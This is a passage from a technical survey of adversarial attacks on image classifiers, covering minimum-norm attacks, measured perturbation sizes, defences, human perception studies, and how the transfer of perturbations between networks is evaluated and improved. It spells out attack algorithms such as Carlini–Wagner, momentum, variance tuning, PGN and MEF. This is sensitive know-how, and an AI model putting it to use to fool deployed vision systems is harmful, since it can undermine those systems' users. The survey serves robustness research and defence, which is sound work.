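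DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS, and found slightly smaller perturbations. On GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, while FGSM's averaged 4.7%. This comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it isn't designed for the L2 norm and had to use a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the L∞ norm instead, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

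A loose estimate of the distance can also mislead someone comparing networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and FGSM after each pass through the data. The DeepFool estimate of robustness fell after the first pass. The FGSM estimate didn't show this drop, and it later overstated the benefit of the training.

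DeepFool also has weaknesses. At each step it moves toward whichever boundary appears closest, it stops at the first one it crosses, and nothing in the published algorithm keeps the pixels between 0 and 1.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to putting a price on size, but changed nearly everything else. They wrote their attack for a chosen label. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, gives the untargeted form, which for the L2 norm amounts to:

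minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − highest wrong logit, −κ)

The second term is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the label is still correct. In the cat example it starts at 1.0 and falls as the dog logit catches up. To find the smallest perturbation, one sets κ = 0. The term then stops falling once the two logits are equal, and after that the optimiser can lower the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 5, the optimiser continues until the wrong logit leads by 5. This makes the perturbation larger but also makes the network more confident in its error, which helps when the attacker wants to fool a second network too.

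Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions for the second term and found that cross-entropy worked poorly. A fixed c has to balance the two terms throughout the search, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when the optimiser should be reducing the perturbation's size. The margin largely avoids this problem because logits change almost linearly between the two images. On MNIST, with the nearest wrong label as the target, cross-entropy gave perturbations about a quarter longer than the margin did.

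To satisfy the pixel limits, the attacker replaces each pixel value with a formula that can't break them:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value uᵢ takes, so the optimiser can adjust u freely. Clipping the pixels after each step would also keep the image valid, but it interferes with optimisers that carry over part of each previous step.

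The attacker finds the constant c by binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. On an MNIST network, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, but above 1 the perturbations grew as c increased. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per image. This makes the attack far slower than DeepFool.

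The L∞ version needs another change because the norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation. A gradient step shrinks that entry but not another that is almost as large, so the second can become the largest and the search can oscillate between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the entries fell below it.

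The extra work produced smaller perturbations under the L2 norm. On their CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 norm was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On Inception-v3, it was 0.32, compared with 0.91. DeepFool's perturbations were therefore about three to five times longer than necessary on these networks, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had believed that DeepFool came close to the minimum.

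### FAB

Most testers today use FAB, Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack, as their minimum-norm attack because AutoAttack includes it. Like DeepFool, FAB treats the boundary as flat near the current image, but it looks only for points on the boundary that are also valid images. It finds the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original, then moves to a mixture of the two, which stops the search from drifting away from the original.

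FAB also continues after the label changes. It moves part of the way back towards the original image and tries to cross the boundary again at a nearer point. It keeps the smallest perturbation that worked, and it doesn't need to search for a constant c. Within AutoAttack, FAB succeeds on an image if this smallest perturbation is within the perturbation budget.

### Converting between norms

For an image with n pixel values, the two norms limit each other:

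‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The norms are equal when only one value changes, and the L2 norm reaches its upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. The earlier figure of about 24 (more exactly, 24.3) is this upper limit for a budget of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, with √n ≈ 55, so a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 1.74. The root mean square (RMS) change already accounts for the number of pixel values, so it is the easiest measure to compare across image sizes.

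On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 each allow perturbations that the other forbids. Spread evenly over the whole image, an L2 perturbation of 0.5 changes each value by only 2.3/255, so the L∞ budget allows larger changes to every value at once. But the L2 budget also lets the attacker change a single value by half the full range, which the L∞ budget forbids. A network's accuracy under one budget therefore can't be converted into its accuracy under the other.

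### Measured sizes

The table gives average perturbation sizes for undefended networks. One grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range. The L∞ figures come from separate runs in which the attack minimised that norm.

| Dataset | Network | Attack | L2 norm | RMS, grey levels | L∞, grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers | L-BFGS | 1.6 | 15 | – |
| MNIST | Convolutional | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 12 | 33 |
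| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Carlini–Wagner | 0.17 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | L-BFGS, targeted | 2.5 | 1.7 | – |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | L-BFGS, targeted | 4.2 | 2.7 | – |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.45 | – |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.0 |

Szegedy and colleagues measured an RMS change of 0.0065 for AlexNet on 64 images. Fooling their six MNIST networks took changes of between 0.058 and 0.14. The network at 0.14, a linear classifier with heavily restricted weights, was the most robust, but it mislabelled 20% of unaltered test digits. On the network at 0.058, random noise with an RMS size of 0.3, about five times that of the adversarial perturbations, caused errors on only 5% of the images.

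The VGG-16 figure comes from Bell, who reran L-BFGS in 2024. Bell also tested an MNIST network with the same layers as one of Szegedy and colleagues' networks, and measured an average perturbation of 0.089, compared with their 0.065. A difference of about a third between two such tests may therefore mean little.

Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and their average counts images it already misclassified as needing no change. Excluding those images would raise the average L2 norm from 0.17 to about 0.21. On ImageNet, they tried 100 random wrong labels per image and kept the one that needed the smallest change, so the true untargeted minimum is probably below their figure of 0.32.

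Photographs need much smaller changes per pixel than handwritten digits. One would expect this from the linear sum in the previous section, which grows with the number of pixel values. But the networks and classes also differ, and Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing perturbation sizes directly between models.

Researchers typically use a budget of 16/255 for transfer attacks. For Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, this budget allows an L2 norm of up to 32.5. That is about 100 times the smallest perturbation in the table, which is enough to fool a network when the attacker has its weights.

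### How much more a defended network withstands

Adversarial training increases these distances considerably. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) compares a WideResNet-34 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, using AutoAttack at several L∞ budgets.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
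| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |

AutoAttack needed a perturbation of less than one grey level to fool the ordinary network on most of the images that network had labelled correctly. The adversarially trained network withstood perturbations of eight grey levels on more than half of the images it had labelled correctly. By that measure, adversarial training made the typical distance to the decision boundary more than eight times as large.

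Adversarial training worked less well on larger photographs with finer distinctions between classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 73.7% accuracy to 0.15% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 27.8% accuracy at that budget, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 34.6%.

The best public results are much better than these. On RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, both at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders among the defended networks:

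| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the L∞ results aren't directly comparable. On both datasets, though, AutoAttack failed on about 80% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records have stood for a while.

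Defended networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each network on the leaderboard with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. Under the L∞ budgets, the defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Saving an image in an 8-bit file rounds away any change smaller than half a grey level. This makes little difference to FGSM at a large budget. If the original is an 8-bit image, a perturbation of at most 8/255 also stays within that limit after rounding, because 8/255 is exactly eight grey levels.

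Rounding can remove the smallest perturbations. An L2 norm of 0.32 on Inception-v3, spread evenly, would change each value by 0.16 of a level, and rounding to whole levels would remove all of it. A perturbation this small has to be uneven to survive rounding. For example, changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 values by one full level each, and leaving the rest alone, gives the same norm.

Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes. When rounding restored the correct label, they searched for a nearby valid image by changing one pixel value at a time, and this always worked. Without rounding, a very small perturbation may exploit a weakness that no ordinary image file can trigger. The smallest perturbations that fool ordinary networks are already close to the finest change a file can store, since the L∞ minimum on Inception-v3 is about one level.

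### Whether people notice

Evidence is mixed on whether perturbations of 8/255 or even 16/255 are imperceptible, as researchers often describe them. In the survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people judged whether bird photographs were perturbed, after seeing perturbed and unperturbed examples. They recognised perturbations of 8/255 more than 80% of the time and those of 4/255 more than half the time, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

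*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) reports a study in which 36 people compared original and altered images side by side. They rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for perturbation budgets up to 8/255 and was above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

Other studies found perturbations much harder to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) attacks models that describe images. In its study, people who knew to look for changes flagged only 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Participants in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also had to name what each picture showed, and nearly all rated images at 16/255 as normal.

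The choice of attack explains part of the disagreement. In another test for *Pushing the Frontier*, ten people each saw 40 images from four attacks, all perturbed at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. The norm also matters. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared five conventional kinds of attack at similar levels of visibility and found L2 attacks the most effective.

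So "imperceptible" is too strong for either budget, unless someone has tested the particular attack on people. The definition of an adversarial example requires only the weaker claim that people still see the same object, which holds up much better. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in images perturbed by up to 32 grey levels, twice the larger budget. Participants chose the wrong animal 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbations were flipped upside down, which largely destroys their effect on networks.

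The perturbations have some effect on people, even at ordinary budgets. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph, perturbed by between 2 and 16 grey levels, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to contain a cat. People chose the version that the networks rated as more cat-like roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget.

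## Measuring whether a perturbation fools other models

The attacks in the last two sections use the weights of the network they attack. To find out whether a perturbation also works on other networks, a tester makes it on a surrogate and tries it on several victims:

1. Choose a surrogate and a set of victims, preferably with different designs.
2. Choose images that all of these networks label correctly.
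3. Fix the norm and the budget, then perturb each image using only the surrogate.
4. Save the results as ordinary image files.
5. Load the files, prepare them the way each victim normally prepares its input, and count the wrong labels.

The attack success rate is the percentage of perturbed images that the victim model mislabels. The total includes images whose perturbation failed even on the surrogate. Some papers instead report the victim's accuracy on the perturbed images, which is 100% minus the success rate, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

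Published tests differ at every one of these steps, and the differences can matter more than the attack.

### An early test on ImageNet

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) conducted the first large study of transfer on ImageNet, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They compared five networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 images that all five labelled correctly.

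The main attack used Adam, a standard optimiser, to raise the surrogate's loss for 100 steps. It put no explicit limit on the perturbation's size, which depended mostly on the learning rate. With a low rate, the RMS change stayed under 2 grey levels, and the images fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. With a much higher rate, the RMS change was about 23 levels and most of the images transferred. The table gives each victim's accuracy on the images made with the higher rate.

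| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

Transfer isn't symmetrical. ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of the images made on GoogLeNet, while GoogLeNet correctly classified only 11% of those made on ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues also noticed that the ResNets weren't clearly better than other models as surrogates for attacking each other. VGG-16, for example, worked as well against ResNet-50 as the two deeper ResNets did. With only 100 images, though, an accuracy of 22% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

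The perturbations were also large. Even an L∞ budget of 16/255 can't produce an RMS change above 16 levels. The table shows that strong perturbations transfer between ImageNet networks, but it provides little evidence about faint ones. In another test, Liu and colleagues took a single gradient step on VGG-16 and lengthened it until the image fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. This worked on every image, but some needed an RMS change of around 80 levels.

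### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks they had collected under one protocol, which follows common practice. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and an L∞ budget of 16/255. Iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 unless an attack required something else.

The tests include seven other ordinary networks and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to clean the image before it is classified. DiffPure does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators.

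The table gives the success rates of the two plainest attacks, FGSM and its iterative version, I-FGSM.

| Network | FGSM, one step | I-FGSM, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
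| Adversarially trained | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% |

I-FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fool that network almost every time, but they fool VGG-16 on only about a third of the images and ViT on one in thirteen. Perturbations from ResNet-50 fool the four vision transformers less often than the three other convolutional networks. These two rows are the baseline for the next three sections, which cover attempts to improve transfer.

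### Overfitting to the surrogate

I-FGSM is the stronger attack on the surrogate but the weaker one on every victim. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A network trained too long on a small dataset learns quirks of that dataset and does worse on new data. Similarly, a perturbation fitted to a single network may do worse on others. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient nine times after the first step, and each time it can exploit some detail of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share.

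This is probably right, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the two attacks don't produce perturbations of the same size. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16 levels. I-FGSM does so only where the gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If the sign is positive in eight steps and negative in two, the value ends up only 9.6 levels from where it started. So FGSM usually makes a larger change in L2 norm under the same L∞ limit.

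Liu and colleagues also ran a one-step attack with an RMS change of about 23 levels, nearly the same size as their 100-step attack. Averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks, the victims' accuracy was about 18% after one step and 20% after 100 steps. One step therefore transferred slightly better, but the difference was much smaller than in the 2026 table and came mostly from images made on GoogLeNet. Perturbations this large may hide an effect that matters at ordinary budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between one-step and many-step attacks is due to overfitting.

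More direct evidence comes from experiments that followed an attack step by step. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on models with hidden weights, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran an untargeted attack against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The attack's success rate peaked after about ten steps and then declined, while the loss on the surrogate kept rising. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also found that extra steps could make attacks that use momentum transfer less well.

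More steps can also help, however. In Suya and colleagues' targeted tests, one attack's success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. The surrogates were already giving the chosen label almost every time near the start of the run, so an attacker who stopped as soon as they were fooled would have missed most of the successes. One who waited for the surrogate's loss to level off would have run the attack on the adversarially trained network for far too long. Suya and colleagues found no signal on the surrogate that reliably shows when to stop. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate on the victims against the number of steps, so that readers can see whether an attack was still improving or already getting worse. Drawing this plot requires access to the victims, which a tester has but an attacker may not.

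### Errors the victim was already making

Wang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong label on a perturbed image, whether or not the victim labelled the original correctly. Suppose a victim mislabels 30 of 100 unaltered images and 40 of the perturbed versions. The formula gives a success rate of 40%. If those 40 include all 30 of the earlier errors, the perturbation caused errors on only 10 of the 70 images the victim originally labelled correctly, or 14%.

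This matters most for defended networks, which tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. The adversarially trained network in the table has an error rate of about 40%, but the rate hardly depends on the attack. Across all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, it stays between 39.7% and 49.7%, while the rate for VGG-16 runs from 36.5% to 95.3%. The defended network would probably have made most of those errors without any attack, so its error rate doesn't show that perturbations transfer to it better than to VGG-16. The same is probably true of randomised smoothing, which has almost the same error rate under both plain attacks. Neither figure can be treated as a measure of transfer without the network's error rate on unaltered images.

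In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a separate group (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) kept only images that every network in their comparison labelled correctly. PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of these images. At 16/255, PGD fooled a ViT on 3.0% and a Swin on 6.8%, compared with 7.5% and 15.7% for I-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark. The filtering probably explains part of that difference, though the step sizes also differ and the networks may too.

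Filtering keeps only the images that every network labels correctly. These are probably easier than average, so the measured success rate may be too low for ordinary images. Adding another victim later also means filtering again. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) filters its images but reports accuracy instead of success rates, partly so that others can add victims more easily. The simplest safeguard is to publish each victim's accuracy before and after the attack.

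### What goes into an average

Papers often rank attacks by a single average. In the 2026 benchmark, this average covers all 13 networks, including the surrogate, on which the attack isn't a transfer attack. I-FGSM averages 27.7% and FGSM 30.3%, so they look almost equal. Without the surrogate, they average 21.7% and 28.7%, and the gap grows from under 3 percentage points to 7.

Measured transfer also depends on which victim models are tested. I-FGSM averages 29% on the three other convolutional networks and 12% on the four transformers, so a paper that tests only older convolutional networks will report much better transfer from ResNet-50 than one that tests only transformers.

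The choice of surrogate can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Li and colleagues compared FIA and NAA, which disturb the surrogate's internal features instead of its final output, on ten surrogates, testing each against the nine other networks. From ResNet-50, FIA did better, reducing the other networks' average accuracy to 68.5%, compared with 70.3% for NAA. From a ViT, NAA did much better, reducing it to 65.0%, compared with 76.1% for FIA. NAA did better on eight of the ten surrogates, so a comparison using only ResNet-50 would have favored the attack that was usually weaker.

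### Weights, files and preprocessing

Two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different networks. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks, has released new weights for its ResNets. The newer versions were trained on more heavily altered images and are somewhat harder to fool. Wang and colleagues recommend using the new weights, but for comparing results across papers, it matters more that each paper states which weights it used.

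They also recommend saving the perturbed images before testing them, since several studies have given the victim model unrounded pixel values directly from the attack. Rounding should make little difference at a budget of 16/255, but the file format may matter more. PNG stores the rounded values exactly, while JPEG compression discards fine detail and can remove part of the perturbation, which is why some defences use it. Wang and colleagues accept either format, so studies should report the format with their results and, for JPEG, the quality setting.

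Victim models in real use also preprocess their inputs. A typical ResNet-50 pipeline resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224 by 224. This can blur a perturbation or shift it relative to the pixels the attacker intended. Li and colleagues found that many papers skipped preprocessing or only resized the image. In their own test, I-FGSM on ResNet-50 reduced the victims' average accuracy to 86.2% without the normal preprocessing and 87.8% with it. The 1.6-point difference is about an eighth of the attack's total effect.

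All these choices add up. The table compares three tests of a plain iterative attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 on ordinary victims.

| Test | Images | Budget | Steps | Victims | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000, unfiltered | 16/255 | 10 | 7 | 19.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000, filtered | 8/255 | 100 | 9 | 12.2% |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities* | 500, filtered | 16/255 | 10 | 3 | 6.2% |

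The third test has the lowest success rate even though its budget is twice that of the second. Its victims are two transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network that borrows from transformer designs. The test therefore includes none of the older networks that perturbations made on ResNet-50 fool most easily. All these figures are correct, but a new attack's 20% success rate under one protocol can't be compared with an old attack's 12% under another.

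### Equal effort

Many newer attacks average several gradients at each step, each computed from a differently altered copy of the image. This usually makes the perturbation more likely to fool other models, but it takes several times as much computation, and papers have often compared these attacks with older ones that computed only one gradient per step.

Zhao and colleagues compared similar attacks using the same number of copies of the image for each, and found that DI, a method from 2019, beat all the later ones. DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. By their count, only about half of the comparisons in earlier work were fair.

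Li and colleagues did a similar check on three attacks whose success had more elaborate explanations. One attack computes 20 gradients around the current image at each step and uses them to correct the direction of the next step. For each attack, they built a simple counterpart with the same kind of random alterations and the same number of gradients, but without the feature that was supposed to make it work. The simple versions transferred at least as well, so averaging the gradients probably accounted for most of the benefit.

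A method that improves a weak baseline can also fail to improve a strong one. Adding NAA to I-FGSM reduced the victims' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. Li and colleagues then combined momentum with several kinds of random alteration, which reduced accuracy to 42.4% without NAA and 42.6% with it. The order of the attacks under I-FGSM therefore didn't predict their order under the better optimiser.

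Counting gradients doesn't make a comparison completely fair either, since some attacks require a lot of other computation at each step. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care about how long an attack takes, not how many steps it has. They ran several targeted attacks for 30 minutes per batch of images. An attack that combined momentum with DI did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had equal time. As they acknowledge, run time depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written, so it's best to report both gradient count and run time.

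Wang and colleagues also object that researchers sometimes compare attacks of different kinds. An attack that alters the image before computing the gradient can usually be combined with one that adds momentum, so beating momentum alone doesn't show that the alteration is a good one. The attack should be tested against others that alter the image. Some later gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark did worse than one from 2021, which suggests that their developers had left a strong competitor out of their comparisons.

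Li and colleagues also guarded against tuning attacks to the images and models used to test them. They chose each attack's settings on 500 separate images, then tried the attacks on 15 further victims that they had not used for tuning. Without a check like this, an attack can overfit to the usual victims, much as a perturbation overfits to its surrogate.

Perturbations with the same L∞ budget can differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks using five measures of visual difference, and almost every attack designed for transfer changed the image more noticeably than PGD did. Part of the improvement in success rates over PGD may therefore come from using more of the budget.

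### What has changed since

The evaluation studies of 2023 have had a limited effect on practice. Wang and colleagues compare attacks within each category in their benchmark and ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, but they keep the conventional budget, the ten steps and the unfiltered success rate. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) also defines transferability as one minus the victim's accuracy on perturbed images, a formula that doesn't exclude errors the victim was already making. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses 2,000 ImageNet images and the usual budget of 16/255, but reports separate averages for ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates and victims, which is more informative than one overall average because the two kinds of network behave very differently.

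*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* makes the strongest recent criticism, which is that a perturbation budget of 16/255 may simply damage an image enough to confuse any network. If so, a high success rate doesn't show that the networks share a weakness. The paper's main test uses 4/255 instead. At that budget, the average success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.8% for plain PGD and from 71.9% to 14.3% for the best of seven attacks.

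Those drops don't prove the point, since every attack gets weaker with a smaller budget. A better check would be to add random noise of the same size and count the errors it causes. If noise of 16/255 rarely changes a label, general damage can't explain a success rate of 70%, though an attack could still damage an image more efficiently than noise does. The paper's targeted tests are more persuasive, because damage alone is unlikely to produce one specific label. At 16/255, PGD's target label never transferred, and the best attack's target label transferred on 11.7% of images. But targeted attacks are harder for other reasons too, so this is a demanding test of whether networks share a weakness.

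To correct for victims that are hard to fool by any means, the same paper proposes dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same victim. In one test, perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ConvNeXt on 1.4% of images. A white-box attack with the same budget fooled the ConvNeXt on 14.2%, so the corrected rate was about 10%. A weak white-box attack raises the corrected rate and makes transfer look better than it is.

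Other researchers think the usual tests understate transfer attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) objects that benchmarks use only undefended surrogates, although an attacker could choose a defended one. Allowing that choice made the expected loss of accuracy 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found a similar effect. At 16/255, PGD from an adversarially trained Swin fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% from an ordinary ResNet-50. *Shared Vulnerabilities* treats this as a sign that the usual protocol overstates transfer, whereas *On the Trade-Off* treats such results as a threat that the protocol misses.

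The two papers address different questions. Someone defending a system needs to know how often the best available attack will succeed, whatever the reason, and should test the system with strong surrogates at every budget an attacker might use. A study of why perturbations transfer needs small budgets, filtered images and a noise control, because without them a high success rate could have several causes.

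## Raising transfer with better gradients and altered images

I-FGSM transfers poorly, probably because it overfits the surrogate. The attacks in this section keep the same surrogate and cross-entropy loss, and change only how the attacker computes each step. Nearly all of them average gradients.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum to the iterative attack in 2017. Instead of following only the newest gradient, the attacker keeps a running sum g and steps along its sign:

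gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇loss(xₜ, y) / ‖∇loss(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by it gives each step's gradient the same weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and the usual value of 1 keeps all of it.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the normalised gradients over three steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). With a decay factor of 1, the running sums are (0.6, 0.4), (1.3, 0.1) and (2.1, 0.3). The second pixel's sum stays positive, so that pixel rises by α at each step. The plain attack lowers the pixel at step two, so it ends only α above where it started.

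This attack, MI-FGSM, won both the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017, according to Tao and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it fools the seven ordinary victim models on 34.3% of images on average, compared with 19.6% for I-FGSM. But a single FGSM step fools them on 28.5%, so momentum mostly recovers the transfer lost by taking many steps. Some of the gain may come from larger perturbations, since momentum moves more pixels to the limit, as in the example.

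### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Variance tuning, a method from 2021, corrects the gradient with information from nearby images. It uses the difference

V(x) = average of ∇loss(x′, y) over random points x′ near x, minus ∇loss(x, y)

and adds V to the gradient before the momentum update. If the attacker uses the V of the current image, the gradient at x cancels and only the neighbourhood average is left. In practice the attacker usually takes V from the previous step, so the cancellation is only approximate.

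Averaging gradients over nearby points helps transfer if the details that differ between networks also change over short distances within one network. Suppose a pixel's gradient is the sum of a constant part, equal to 1, and a random part that varies independently from point to point with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. Averaging over 20 points reduces the random part's standard deviation to 0.67, and the sign is wrong about 7% of the time. Other networks may share the constant part, though this isn't guaranteed, but they are unlikely to share the random part.

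Variance tuning samples points from a wide neighbourhood around the current image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compares several such attacks. In its comparison, variance tuning can sample points up to 24 grey levels from the current image, although the perturbation itself may not exceed 16. If each step computes a gradient at 20 samples and at the image itself, ten steps take 210 gradients instead of 10.

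### Flat maxima

Other attacks look for a flat maximum of the loss, where the loss stays high at nearby images, rather than a sharp one, where it drops quickly. Suppose the attacker can choose between an image with a loss of 6, whose neighbours have losses from 1 to 6, and an image with a loss of 5, whose neighbours have losses from 4.5 to 5. An ordinary attack picks the first. If the victim's loss is similar to the surrogate's but slightly shifted, the second is the safer choice. The idea comes from training, where networks whose weights are at a flat minimum of the loss often do better on new data.

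PGN, from 2023, subtracts a penalty for steepness:

maximise loss(x) − λ · ‖∇loss(x′)‖₂, for random points x′ near x

Climbing this objective requires the derivative of a gradient, which means second derivatives. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 22 billion of them. PGN avoids computing them by comparing gradients at two points. From x′, the attacker takes a short step of length h down the loss to a point x″. The change in the gradient between the two points, divided by h, approximates the second derivatives that matter. If the attacker measures the loss at x′ as well, the direction to follow becomes:

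(1 − λ/h) · ∇loss(x′) + (λ/h) · ∇loss(x″)

So the penalty becomes another weighted average of gradients, one of them taken at a point where the loss is slightly lower. With 20 random points, two gradients for each and ten steps, PGN needs 400 gradients per image.

MEF comes from the same paper by Qiu and colleagues, whose first version called it neighbourhood conditional sampling. It maximises the average loss around the image minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and pays special attention to the worst neighbours. Each step works as follows:

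1. Draw 20 random points within 32 grey levels of the current image.
2. Move each point by up to 2.4 levels in a direction that should lower the loss, which the attacker estimates from the gradients of earlier steps.
3. Compute the gradient at each moved point and average the results.
4. Add the average to the momentum and take a step along its sign.

Because step 2 reuses old gradients, the attack computes only 200 in total, half as many as PGN. Qiu and colleagues also derived PGN and an older attack, RAP, as special cases. RAP maximises the lowest loss it can find near the image, searching again for the lowest-loss point at each step. In their settings, RAP takes 400 steps, most with ten inner steps, and computes roughly 3,400 gradients.

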